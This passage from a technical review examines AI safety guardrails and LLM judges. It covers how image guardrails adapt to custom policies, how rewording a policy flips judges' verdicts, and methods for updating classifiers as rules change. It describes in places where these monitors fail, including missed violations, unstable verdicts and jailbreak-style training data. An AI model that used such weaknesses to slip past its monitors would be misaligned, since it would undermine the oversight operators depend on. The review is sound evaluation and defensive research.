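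Removing the pair loss from the second stage lowered the 7B model's average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. The model already had an F1 of 72.9 after the first stage, so this drop exaggerates the importance of the pairs. The second stage raised the paired score only from about 70 to 72.1, because a gain on held-out policies (57.5 to 70.4) was mostly offset by a loss on familiar ones (83.1 to 73.8). Most of the improvement over the original model, which had a paired score of 4.8, came from ordinary training on many different policies. DynaGuard's gains on text also came from this kind of training.

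Writing a rationale before the verdict didn't help PolicyShiftGuard. A 7B version that did so had an average F1 of 64.6, although it was also trained with a different method. Without a rationale, PolicyShiftGuard 7B answers in 0.16 seconds, while Gemini 3 Flash takes 6 seconds.

### A rule that works backwards

PolicyShiftGuard 7B has an F1 of 86.8 on familiar policies and 67.0 on held-out ones, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 74.2. Much of this gap comes from a single policy for a bank's identity-document upload page, which blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. All four privacy policies in the training data instead block such documents.

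PolicyShiftGuard 7B got 15.3% of the 150 cases under this policy right, while Gemini got 92.0%. The policy seems to block nearly all of these images, since a small Qwen model that caught no unsafe case in the held-out half got none of them right. PolicyShiftGuard must therefore have passed most of the selfies and street scenes that the bank wanted to reject. Without these 150 cases, its accuracy on held-out policies would be 79.5% instead of 69.9%, slightly above Gemini's 75.9%.

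The paired score almost certainly misses this failure, because there is only one held-out privacy policy and an image therefore can't have opposite correct verdicts in that category. Nudity and text in images also have one held-out policy each. These three categories make up 294 of the 1,000 held-out cases, and the paired score of 70.4 should leave them all out.

The held-out policies may also be less new than a customer's own rules, because they recombine the same 53 attributes. A company could easily need a rule about something that none of those attributes describes.

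### Training on one policy

Most image guardrails, unlike PolicyShiftGuard, learn from a single policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how this single-policy training affects a guardrail's verdicts under other policies. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, consists of unsafe images and edited copies in which only the offending part has changed, for example from a weapon to a camera. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies. L1 allows everything, L3 and L4 are close to ordinary social norms, and L5 bans even a kiss.

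The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained on one policy at a time and tested on all five. For L1, where no image is unsafe, it gives accuracy instead.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
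| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The changes in the L1 row are large but uninformative, because a model that sees only the label "safe" in training will learn to write "safe". The L4 row is better evidence. Supervised training on L4 raised the score on that policy by 3 points and lowered it on L5 by 12. Training on L5 did less damage, lowering the score on L1 by 7 points and raising it slightly on L3 and L4.

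Reinforcement learning overfits less than supervised training, as Piao and colleagues conclude, but it also learned less. It gained 2.5 points on L5, while supervised training gained 14.

The researchers' own guardrail, SafeGuard-VL, was trained by reinforcement learning with a policy in each prompt. They compared it with QwenGuard 7B, which was trained on the same data with supervised learning. QwenGuard scores 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanies its training data but 32.8 on SafeEditBench, well below the 48.7 of the same model before this training. QwenGuard had also partly stopped following instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it wrote a safety assessment instead.

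The reinforcement-learning version of SafeGuard-VL scores 45.6 on SafeEditBench, which avoids most of this damage but remains below the untrained model. Adding edited image pairs to its training raised the score to 49.4, less than one point above the untrained model. PolicyShiftGuard 7B scores 61.7 on the same benchmark, which suggests that training on varied policies matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

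### Checking one rule at a time

SingGuard, the guardrail family from Ant Group, compares the content with each rule in the supplied policy. Its slow mode describes the content, marks every rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and returns "unsafe" with the name of the rule that was hit. Its fast mode gives only the verdict and the rule. Its hybrid mode gives the verdict first and continues with the rule-by-rule check only if its confidence is low.

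The training data include the same content under edited policies, with a new label each time. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final answer, but the training skips the first word of the output, the quick verdict, because the reasoning might otherwise just justify that word.

Their test of changing rules has 2,000 examples, 500 of each type below. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Correct verdict, default policy → supplied policy | Qwen3-VL 8B | SingGuard, slow |
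|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 74.2 |

SingGuard's whole gain comes from catching more violations. It is no better than the untrained model at allowing content that the supplied policy no longer bans, and it still misses 43% of violations of newly added rules. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a guardrail gets both verdicts right for the same content, which the paired score measures.

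This test may be weak evidence about images, because both text-only Qwen3 models in it beat the Qwen3-VL models of the same size. Many of the examples probably don't need a picture. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guardrail accepts an image and a custom policy together, but the team tested custom policies on text benchmarks.

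The hybrid mode is the most practical of the three. It reaches 73.8% in 0.67 seconds per example, while the slow mode takes 7.28 seconds to reach 74.2%. The fast mode can check many rules separately while processing the image and text only once. Each rule can draw on the image and text but not on the other rules. With 30 rules, this made the smallest model more than five times faster. As with text guardrails, the operator must keep each rule together with its exceptions.

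### When the picture doesn't settle the question

PolicyShiftBench treats "medical context" as something visible in the image. But a user may upload the anatomical photograph without a caption, and the picture alone doesn't show whether it is for a lecture. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when such information is missing. It breaks the published rules of platforms like Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another, and includes 2,166 cases with an image and text. In some cases, the correct verdict depends on a missing fact about the audience or purpose.

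The best of ten models scored 64.5 out of 100 at telling these cases from the ones it could decide, measured by the average F1 of the two classes. Random guessing would score around 50. The best score for identifying how rules affect each other was 64.8, and some safety models scored below 7. This second task uses only the policy text, so part of the difficulty with images under changing policies comes from reading the policies.

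Tests on real posts also suggest that supplying a policy doesn't make a fixed-policy guardrail follow it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its own rules. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. General models did use the policy, and adding detailed definitions and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best F1 was 0.60, for Gemini 3.5, but only 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a few posts could change the ranking.

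### Different scores for the same guardrail

UnsafeBench, the collection of labelled photographs and generated images, gives each image one label and supplies no policy text. Published F1 scores on it, out of 100, differ widely for the same guardrails:

| Guardrail | *SingGuard* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84.2 | 38.9 (7B), 48.0 (3B) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
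| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 62.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 53.2 | 47.3 |

GuardReasoner-VL is the best existing guardrail in one column, but in the other it does worse than flagging every image, which would score about 55. The most likely reason is a difference in prompts. Piao and colleagues added OpenAI's content policy to their prompt to make up for the missing text. Song and colleagues report matching scores for SafeGuard-VL and ShieldGemma 2, so the two papers probably share a set-up. *SingGuard* tested every model through one common interface and counted unreadable answers as errors. A guardrail that learned one list of categories and one answer format can do badly when the prompt contains another. Young found that ShieldGemma 2B is similarly sensitive to the prompt template on text.

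Nobody has run GuardReasoner-VL with both prompts on the same images, so the cause is still a guess. Until someone does, UnsafeBench scores are comparable only within one paper. Before using one of these guardrails, an operator should test it with the exact policy text and answer format the service will use.

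## Does rewording a policy change the verdict?

When a guardrail reads its policy with every request, the policy's wording helps determine the verdict. Suppose an editor at the school moves the exception for chemistry lessons out of the alcohol rule and into a list of exceptions at the top of the page. The rules are the same, but some verdicts may change. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the appeal of letting operators change their moderation by editing a sentence, but concludes that this approach isn't stable enough on its own.

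A good guardrail changes its verdict when the rules of a policy change, but not when only their wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call this policy invariance. Policy invariance concerns the text of the rules, whereas Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases of the content being judged.

### Three principles and a set of rewrites

Weng and colleagues tested general language models as judges of AI agents. Each judge reads a six-point safety policy and a log of what an agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". The logs come from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Three principles define a good judge:

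1. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning doesn't change the verdict.
2. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changes verdicts from unsafe to safe, in proportion to the difference between the policies.
3. Any remaining instability falls on ambiguous cases. ASSEBench has two human labels for each log, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and a case counts as clear if the two labels agree.

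For the first principle, a language model rewrote the policy in three ways. The paper illustrates them with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization":

- **Syntax:** the clause becomes passive.
- **Synonyms:** "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."
- **Exception placement:** the clause now starts with the exception, "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable."

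Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the rule, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

I would expect a lawyer to dispute two of those examples.

 

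Consent usually comes from the person the data describe, but authorization can come from an employer. The original clause also makes authorization necessary for sharing, while the version that puts the exception first makes it sufficient. If the tested rewrites changed the meaning in similar ways, some of the different verdicts were reasonable responses to a slightly different rule.

### The excess flip rate

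A language model can give different verdicts on two identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each unchanged prompt three times and counted how often two runs disagreed. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite minus the share that differ between identical runs. For example, if 24 of 200 verdicts (12%) change after a rewrite and 4% differ between identical runs, the excess is 8 percentage points. Noise accounts for about 8 of the 24 changes, and the rewrite accounts for the other 16.

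The correction may subtract slightly too much, because the comparison seems to be with the majority verdict of the three runs, which varies less than a single run. If a judge labels a log unsafe 10% of the time, two single runs differ 18% of the time, but a single run differs from the majority of three 12% of the time. This could explain why some excess rates are negative.

The table gives the excess flip rate for each rewrite. The last column shows how many verdicts changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

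| Judge | Identical runs differ | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception placement | Strict → lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 9.1% excess flips, is DeepSeek's result for exception placement, but Gemini's result for syntax is higher, at 10.4%. Gemini also returned unreadable answers for 153 of 735 rewritten prompts, which the table leaves out. If each of those counted as a flip, Gemini's average excess would rise from 7.6% to 26.6%.

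Exceptions seem to be a general weak point. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that, in one part of its tests, models generally answered less consistently across identical runs when the definition contained an exception.

Rewording a policy can improve a verdict. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge called the refusal unsafe on every run under the original policy. Moving the exception changed the verdict to safe, which seems correct.

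### Strict and lenient policies

The strict policy forbids any sharing of user data unless the user authorised that exact recipient, and instructs the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy covers the same six points but requires clear evidence of a violation or significant harm, and favors "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, 515 of them from unsafe to safe.

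The verdicts change in the right direction, but probably by too much. The four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear cases, which people had labelled the same way under both standards. The comparison is imperfect because the human standards weren't worded like these two policies.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. The table doesn't support that for the switch from strict to lenient, which changed 70.5% of DeepSeek's verdicts, compared with an average excess flip rate of 3.5% for equivalent rewrites. A smaller rule change, from "must not" to "should avoid", supports the claim better, because all four smaller judges had a lower excess flip rate for it than for moving an exception.

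### How can a judge be stable and still flip on clear cases?

Between 18% and 43% of all flips occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite, or 15% to 34% without the exception rewrites. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study, the figure is 31%, although its excess flip rate was negative.

Both results can be true because the 31% is a share of all flips, including those caused by noise. Suppose a judge sees 100 clear cases. Six verdicts differ between identical runs, and six change after an equivalent rewrite, so the excess is zero. If the judge flips 20 times in the whole experiment, those six flips are 30% of the total. The judge is noisy on clear cases, but these flips are not evidence that the new wording changed its verdicts.

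If flips had fallen evenly over cases and rewrites, about 40% would have been on clear cases under equivalent rewrites, so a share of 31% is not high. The 40% follows because about two-thirds of GPT-5.6-sol's ASSEBench cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent (the other two deliberately shifted the policy a little). The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence that wording matters. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all significantly above zero.

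This weakness carries over to the study's summary measure, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × *E* + 0.3 × (1 − *D*) + 0.3 × *U*)

*E* is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites (zero if negative), *D* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. A perfect score is 1, and negative scores count as zero. GPT-5.6-sol has an *E* of 0, a *D* of 1 and a *U* of 0.31, so it scores 0.54 and is graded "fragile". The whole deduction comes from *U*, which noise inflates.

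GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, Claude Haiku 0.47, DeepSeek 0.28 and Gemini between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how its unreadable answers are counted. These rankings don't carry over to other policies. Under a second policy, DeepSeek scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.64, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the largest, so an operator would have to run the test on its own policy.

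### Do the results apply to content guardrails?

The judges in this study were general models that assessed agents' actions under a short English policy. Content guardrails usually read a single message, and some, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained specifically to apply supplied policies. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to guardrails, but the mechanism is the same because the policy is text in the model's input. Li and colleagues had already found that shuffling independent rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy.

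Majumdar and colleagues found fairly stable verdicts when models moderated Bluesky posts, a task closer to a content guardrail's. When they added explanations and detailed rules to a short policy, 95–96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. The effect on flagged posts can still be large when violations are rare. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under one version and only 40 of those 80 under another, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged but it flags half as many posts.

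A stable verdict is also of little use if the model ignores the policy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion in a set of grading instructions, which also reversed the correct verdict. The judge followed the reversal in only 17% of cases for one set of replies and 32% for another. Such a judge could easily pass a test that rewords the policy without changing its meaning, as could an image guardrail that gives the same verdict under every policy. That test is therefore informative only alongside one that changes the rules.

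Noise can also make a judge look stable under rewording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reworded the instructions for 25 general judges. When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Llama 4 Scout agreed with itself 97% of the time on identical prompts and 64% after rewording, a drop of 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only 5 points, from 67% to 62%, although its ratings were less consistent overall. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. GPT-5.6-sol, at about 94%, would meet that threshold.

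Across the 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on these ratings and by 3 to 6 points on the three tasks with two possible answers. Rewording a policy will therefore probably change more verdicts when a guardrail rates severity than when it answers "safe" or "unsafe".

### Equally accurate prompts that disagree

Two wordings of a policy can be about equally accurate on labelled examples and still give different verdicts, so comparing their accuracy, as operators often do, isn't enough to choose between them. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of one moderation policy and had it classify requests for playlists from a music platform. A version with altered punctuation was 78.90% accurate and a concise version 78.97%, a difference well within chance. Their accuracy on individual categories of harm still differed,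 so the two versions must have given different verdicts on some requests.

Two equally accurate prompts can still disagree often. Each prompt is wrong on about 21% of requests, so they could disagree on anywhere from none to about 42% of requests, depending on how much their errors overlap. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls this prompt multiplicity. An arbitrary choice between two equally accurate prompts can therefore decide whether a user's post stays up. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) described the same problem for trained classifiers and noted that it makes a consistent policy difficult to enforce.

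Palla and colleagues report accuracy by category, which doesn't show how many individual answers differed, and annotators didn't confirm that the policy versions were equivalent. Larger models were less sensitive to the wording, but even the most capable ones were about five points more accurate on hate speech with a policy written for human annotators than with a structured one, while their average accuracy was nearly the same.

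### Checking a new wording before using it

The cheapest safeguard is to treat an edit to the policy like a change to software and test it first:

1. Run the old wording twice and the new wording once on the same set of messages.
2. Subtract the share of verdicts that differ between the two old runs from the share that changed with the new wording.
3. Have a person read every changed verdict, because the excess flip rate doesn't show which wording is right.

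If 5% of verdicts differ between identical runs, an operator needs about 185 messages to detect that rewording the policy raises that rate by 5 percentage points, and 477 to detect a rise of 3 points, according to the formula that Weng and colleagues use. The test set should contain many borderline messages, since most ordinary ones are safe under any wording.

Palla and colleagues also recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it. If a user complains about a blocked post, the operator can then look up which wording was in force and rerun the post under the others.

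An operator can also run several wordings of a policy and take the majority verdict, or send a message to a reviewer when the verdicts differ. Weng and colleagues leave this for future work, but they calculate what a vote among three different judges could achieve. If each judge has a 4% chance of flipping on a clear case, and the flips are independent, the majority flips at most 3 × 0.04², or about 0.5%, of the time. Different judges did tend to flip on different cases. A single judge would probably repeat more of its errors across wordings, so the gain would be smaller, and three wordings need three times the compute of one.

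Training can address the cause more directly. *SingGuard* trains on several versions of each policy, so the model can't rely on the order of the rules, the length of the prompt or the category titles. Song and colleagues included rephrased policies in the training data for PolicyShiftGuard. The main scores of both guardrails measure whether verdicts are right under different policies, so they don't show how much the rephrasing helped. Comparing the excess flip rate before and after training would show this.

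Adding a rule can also change the verdicts on existing rules. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had judges check several criteria in a single pass and varied which criteria appeared together. Only a third of the samples got fully consistent verdicts. The paper proposes training the judge so that its verdicts in the combined check match those it gives on each criterion alone. Like consistency training on paraphrases, this can preserve the judge's mistakes.

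## How can a guardrail be updated when norms change?

After hearing from its chemistry teachers, the school that banned all discussion of alcohol now allows questions about fermentation as a chemical process. Four pupils' questions show what the guardrail update has to do.

| Question | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| How does wine ferment? | Unsafe | Safe |
| Which wine goes with chicken? | Unsafe | Unsafe |
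| How can I ferment juice in my room and make it strong? | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Why does bread dough rise? | Safe | Safe |

Only one verdict should change. The home-brewing question is the hard one, because it shares its vocabulary with the chemistry question.

### Switching categories and moving thresholds

On the platform in *OpenGuardrails*, each request can set the threshold as well as the list of unsafe categories. The guardrail's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the software turns the logits *z* of these two candidates into a harm score:

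*p* = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / [exp(*z*(safe)) + exp(*z*(unsafe))]

With logits of 1.4 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe", the score is 0.69. Changing either setting takes no labels or training.

Neither setting can make the school's exception. Even if the platform had a category for alcohol, switching it off would also allow the questions about wine with chicken and about home brewing. Raising the threshold allows the lowest-scoring questions first. If the chemistry question scores 0.69 and the home-brewing question 0.64, any threshold high enough to allow the chemistry question also allows the home-brewing one. The threshold also applies to every active category, so raising it would allow some threats and insults too.

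The paper describes high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a low threshold, but its formula gives the "high" level a threshold of 0.7. Operators should therefore check whether raising the sensitivity level makes the guardrail flag more content or less.

The model has an average F1 of 87.1 on six ordinary benchmarks of English prompts, compared with 84.3 for Qwen3Guard 8B in its better mode. These benchmarks have fixed labels, so the scores don't measure whether the right verdicts change when an operator switches a category off.

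### Editing the written rules

If the school's guardrail reads its policy with every request, the school can add a sentence that allows questions about the chemistry of fermentation but not about making drinks. The edit needs no training data, but models apply exceptions least reliably, and rewording a policy can by itself flip some verdicts.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, measured the effect of one round of edits. Their guardrail protects AI agents that deal with Uber's customers. It blocks attacks and can also block harmless requests outside an agent's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reads a policy that lists what users may ask and what the agent may answer, then returns a one-token verdict.

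The test had 892 messages that the guardrail should block and 1,004 that it should allow.

| Policy text | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed intents | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Lists of allowed and banned intents | 2.0% | 8.2% |

For the revision, the researchers studied the guardrail's mistakes and tightened entries that were too broad. Wrong approvals fell from about 88 messages to 42. These figures probably overstate the improvement because the mistakes came from the same benchmark used to measure it, though the researchers also validated the gain on held-out splits.

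As the last row shows, adding a list of banned intents to the list of allowed ones increased the number of legitimate messages the guardrail blocked from 36 to about 82. Pal and colleagues recommend removing overlaps between the two lists, since a request that matches both gives the model conflicting evidence. The school's edit creates such an overlap if it puts fermentation on the allowed list and leaves "all discussion of alcohol" on the banned one, so the school should narrow the ban at the same time.

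### Relabelling stored cases

A guardrail can also take its policy from examples. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. A frozen model extracts the main claim, the topic and the most suspicious phrases from a post.
2. Software finds the 16 stored cases most similar to this extract.
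3. Each stored case votes for its own label, provided that its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

To change a rule, the operator relabels the cases it affects. The school would relabel its stored questions on the chemistry of fermentation as safe. If nine stored cases vote on "How does wine ferment?" and the school has relabelled six of them, the verdict is safe. If the school has relabelled only two, the question stays blocked by seven votes to two.

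The test used 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. New exemption rules changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision over the four levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The precision of a classifier fine-tuned on the posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%.

A drop of roughly that size is expected if nobody retrained the classifier. Its old verdicts would still be right on about 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, or 61% of all posts, plus a few where an old mistake matched the new label. The comparison is therefore probably between an updated library and an outdated classifier. The library had 40,000 cases, so updating it took about 8,000 new labels if the changes were spread evenly across the library. An operator would want to know how well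 the classifier does after retraining on the same 8,000 labels.

### Learning from reported mistakes

Many local norms never reach a written policy, and the operator learns of them only when users complain. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a guardrail for AI agents that builds a memory from such complaints while the model itself stays fixed. At the school it would work as follows:

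1. A pupil reports that the guardrail wrongly blocked the question about wine.
2. At the end of the day, a larger model reads all the reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules, such as "Questions about the chemistry of fermentation are fine." Software merges rules with nearly the same meaning.
3. Software groups similar cases. If one group contains both verdicts, say for wine chemistry and home brewing, it writes a narrow local rule for each side.
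4. For each new question, the software retrieves at most two broad and two local rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt. If no rule qualifies, the guardrail decides as before.

A broad rule takes effect only when its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.55 by default. If *s* reports support the rule and *c* contradict it, its confidence is the 5% quantile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. Without contradictions this equals 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)), which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. At the default threshold, a rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or seven if one report contradicts it.

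In a simulation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days, covering privacy and harmful requests to agents, and received a correction for every mistake. With LiSA, its average F1 on separate test cases was 0.962, compared with 0.818 without a memory and 0.936 with broad rules alone. Removing LiSA's local rules lowered the score to 0.931, while removing its confidence check lowered it only to 0.959.

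A new rule can pass the confidence check on the strength of unrelated reports, because it starts with the support of every report from that day with the same corrected verdict, whatever the subject. If six pupils each report a wrongly blocked question on a different subject, a rule about fermentation starts with six supporting reports and takes effect at once.

The simulation also tested LiSA only on norms that stayed the same. LiSA would be slow to drop an outdated rule. If 20 reports supported a rule against alcohol questions and none contradicted it, the rule would stay active until nine contradicting reports arrived. A school that knows when a norm changes would do better to delete the old rule from LiSA's memory.

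### Adding parts to a frozen model

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a separate network that reads a set of safety policies and generates a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, that makes a language model follow them. The operator switches a policy off by hiding it from this network. Training a separate model for every combination of *n* policies would take 2ⁿ models, or 256 for eight policies, but this method needs one.

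The researchers adapted the model that answers the user, not a guardrail, so the results only suggest what an adapter could do for a guardrail. With all policies on, 97.6% of replies from the adapted 7-billion-parameter model were safe, compared with 93.6% when the prompt contained the policies and 80.0% for the original model. Removing the policies from the prompt reduced the average number of tokens per reply from 2,082 to 577.

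When the researchers turned off the privacy and sexual-content policies together, a combination absent from training, the larger model reasoned about them 54% and 31% less often, respectively. As a side effect, it reasoned 34% more often about misinformation, a policy that was still on. The same test with policies in the prompt, or with separately trained models, reduced reasoning about misinformation by a similar amount. All of these policies were in the training data, whereas the school's rule would be new text. Switching that rule on or off would still not create an exception.

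*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist models, or to none if it looks safe. The specialists cover areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and each has 0.6 billion parameters. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers train one new specialist, leave the old ones unchanged and update the router with 20% of the data from all domains.

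Overall, RouteGuard is only slightly better than a single model. Its largest version has an F1 of 71.0 for naming the category of harm, averaged over 15 categories, compared with 70.5 for the best single model trained on the same data. Its specialist models help most in unusual domains. The specialist for AI agents' actions scores 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single model of the same size.

The final verdict combines everything that the chosen specialists flag, so a new specialist can add violations but can't cancel one. The school could introduce its ban on alcohol this way. To allow the chemistry question, it would have to retrain the alcohol specialist or train the router to skip that specialist for such questions.

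### Retraining from edited rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* starts from a written "constitution" with two lists, one of prohibited and one of permitted content. In the chemical-weapons example, "Purifying restricted chemicals" is on the prohibited list and "Explaining high-school chemistry" on the permitted one. To change a rule, the developers edit the lists and rebuild the training data:

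1. A language model writes questions and replies for every entry on both lists.
2. Further steps paraphrase and translate them, and disguise some as jailbreaks.
3. The developers train the classifiers on this material, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The school would put "explaining how fermentation works" on the permitted list and keep "making alcoholic drinks" on the prohibited one. Nobody has to label examples by hand, but the classifier learns the language model's interpretation of the rules. If that model writes home-brewing questions under "explaining how fermentation works", the classifier will allow them.

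Anthropic updated its prototype classifiers by training an improved version on a new constitution about chemical weapons. With the new classifiers, the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them, and needed 23.7% more compute to run. Because these results describe one finished system, they don't show how much verdicts change between versions on categories whose rules stayed the same.

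*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier, applies the same idea to each rule. Each rule states both the harmful behaviour and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support or high-level education. The developers then generate harmless examples that are close in topic and vocabulary to the harmful ones. For the school, the chemistry question and the home-brewing question would be such a pair.

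Retraining takes fewer resources with a small guardrail such as LeanGuard, which needs little data. If people label the new examples, the choice of examples also matters. *DriftGuard* (2026) updated a toxic-comment classifier with either a random balanced sample or a set of examples that were high-risk or had uncertain classifications. The high-risk and uncertain examples raised recall on toxic comments from 85.0% to 87.8% and accuracy from 82.4% to 83.3%.

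### What each method costs

| Method | Changes it handles | Labels needed | Cost per request | Risk to other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories and threshold (OpenGuardrails) | Existing categories on or off, stricter or looser overall | None | One call, under 275 ms for 95% of requests | A new threshold affects every active category |
| Edited policy text (Persona Guardrail) | Any rule that fits in words, exceptions least reliably | None for the edit, some for testing | One call, about 60 ms or less for 90% of requests | New text can change verdicts on old rules |
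| Relabelled cases (CaseLaw) | Moved boundaries and exceptions | About 8,000 in the published test | One extraction by a model and a search | Mostly limited to similar content |
| Memory of corrections (LiSA) | Unwritten local norms | Users' reports of mistakes | One call with up to four extra rules, plus a search | A broad rule can reach too far |
| Generated adapters (Compliance2LoRA) | Known policies on or off | None per switch after the first training | About 580 tokens, against 2,080 with policies in the prompt | Side effects on policies that stay on |
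| Router and specialists (RouteGuard) | New kinds of harm | Examples for the new specialist, plus 20% of all data for the router | A router and any specialists it chooses | The router can skip the right specialist |
| Retraining from written rules (constitutional classifiers) | Any rule, including exceptions | None by hand | 23.7% on top of the protected model | Every verdict can move |

The costs come from different models and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. The school can state its new rule in one sentence, so it makes sense to start by changing the policy text, which it can correct the same afternoon. If the guardrail keeps mishandling exceptions, the school can use the same text as the specification for retraining.

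### Do repeated updates erase older rules?

Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The most direct evidence of this in guardrails comes from Mo and colleagues, who introduced five domains of harm one after another and fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models on each. These models became worse at naming categories of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance because its old specialists didn't change. The second stage of training similarly lowered the image guardrail PolicyShiftGuard's score on familiar policies.

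*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports how much performance a Qwen3 language model lost on earlier tasks after it learned several in sequence. The average loss was 18.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 4.3 points when training examples were selected by how strongly each would change the model's parameters. The tasks included school mathematics and medical questions, so the figures don't transfer to guardrails, but they show that the choice of examples can matter a great deal.

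The usual remedy is to mix old examples into each update, as Piet and colleagues did with their jailbreak detector. After a rule changes, some of the old examples have the wrong label. If the school retrains on last year's data without correcting those labels, the guardrail relearns the ban on fermentation questions.

Methods that don't change the parameters can't forget in this sense, but their rule lists and case libraries grow, and guardrails already make more mistakes on long lists of rules. It is unknown how well any of these methods would work over years of changes, since the tests cover only one change of rules for CaseLaw, five added domains for RouteGuard and at most ten days for LiSA.

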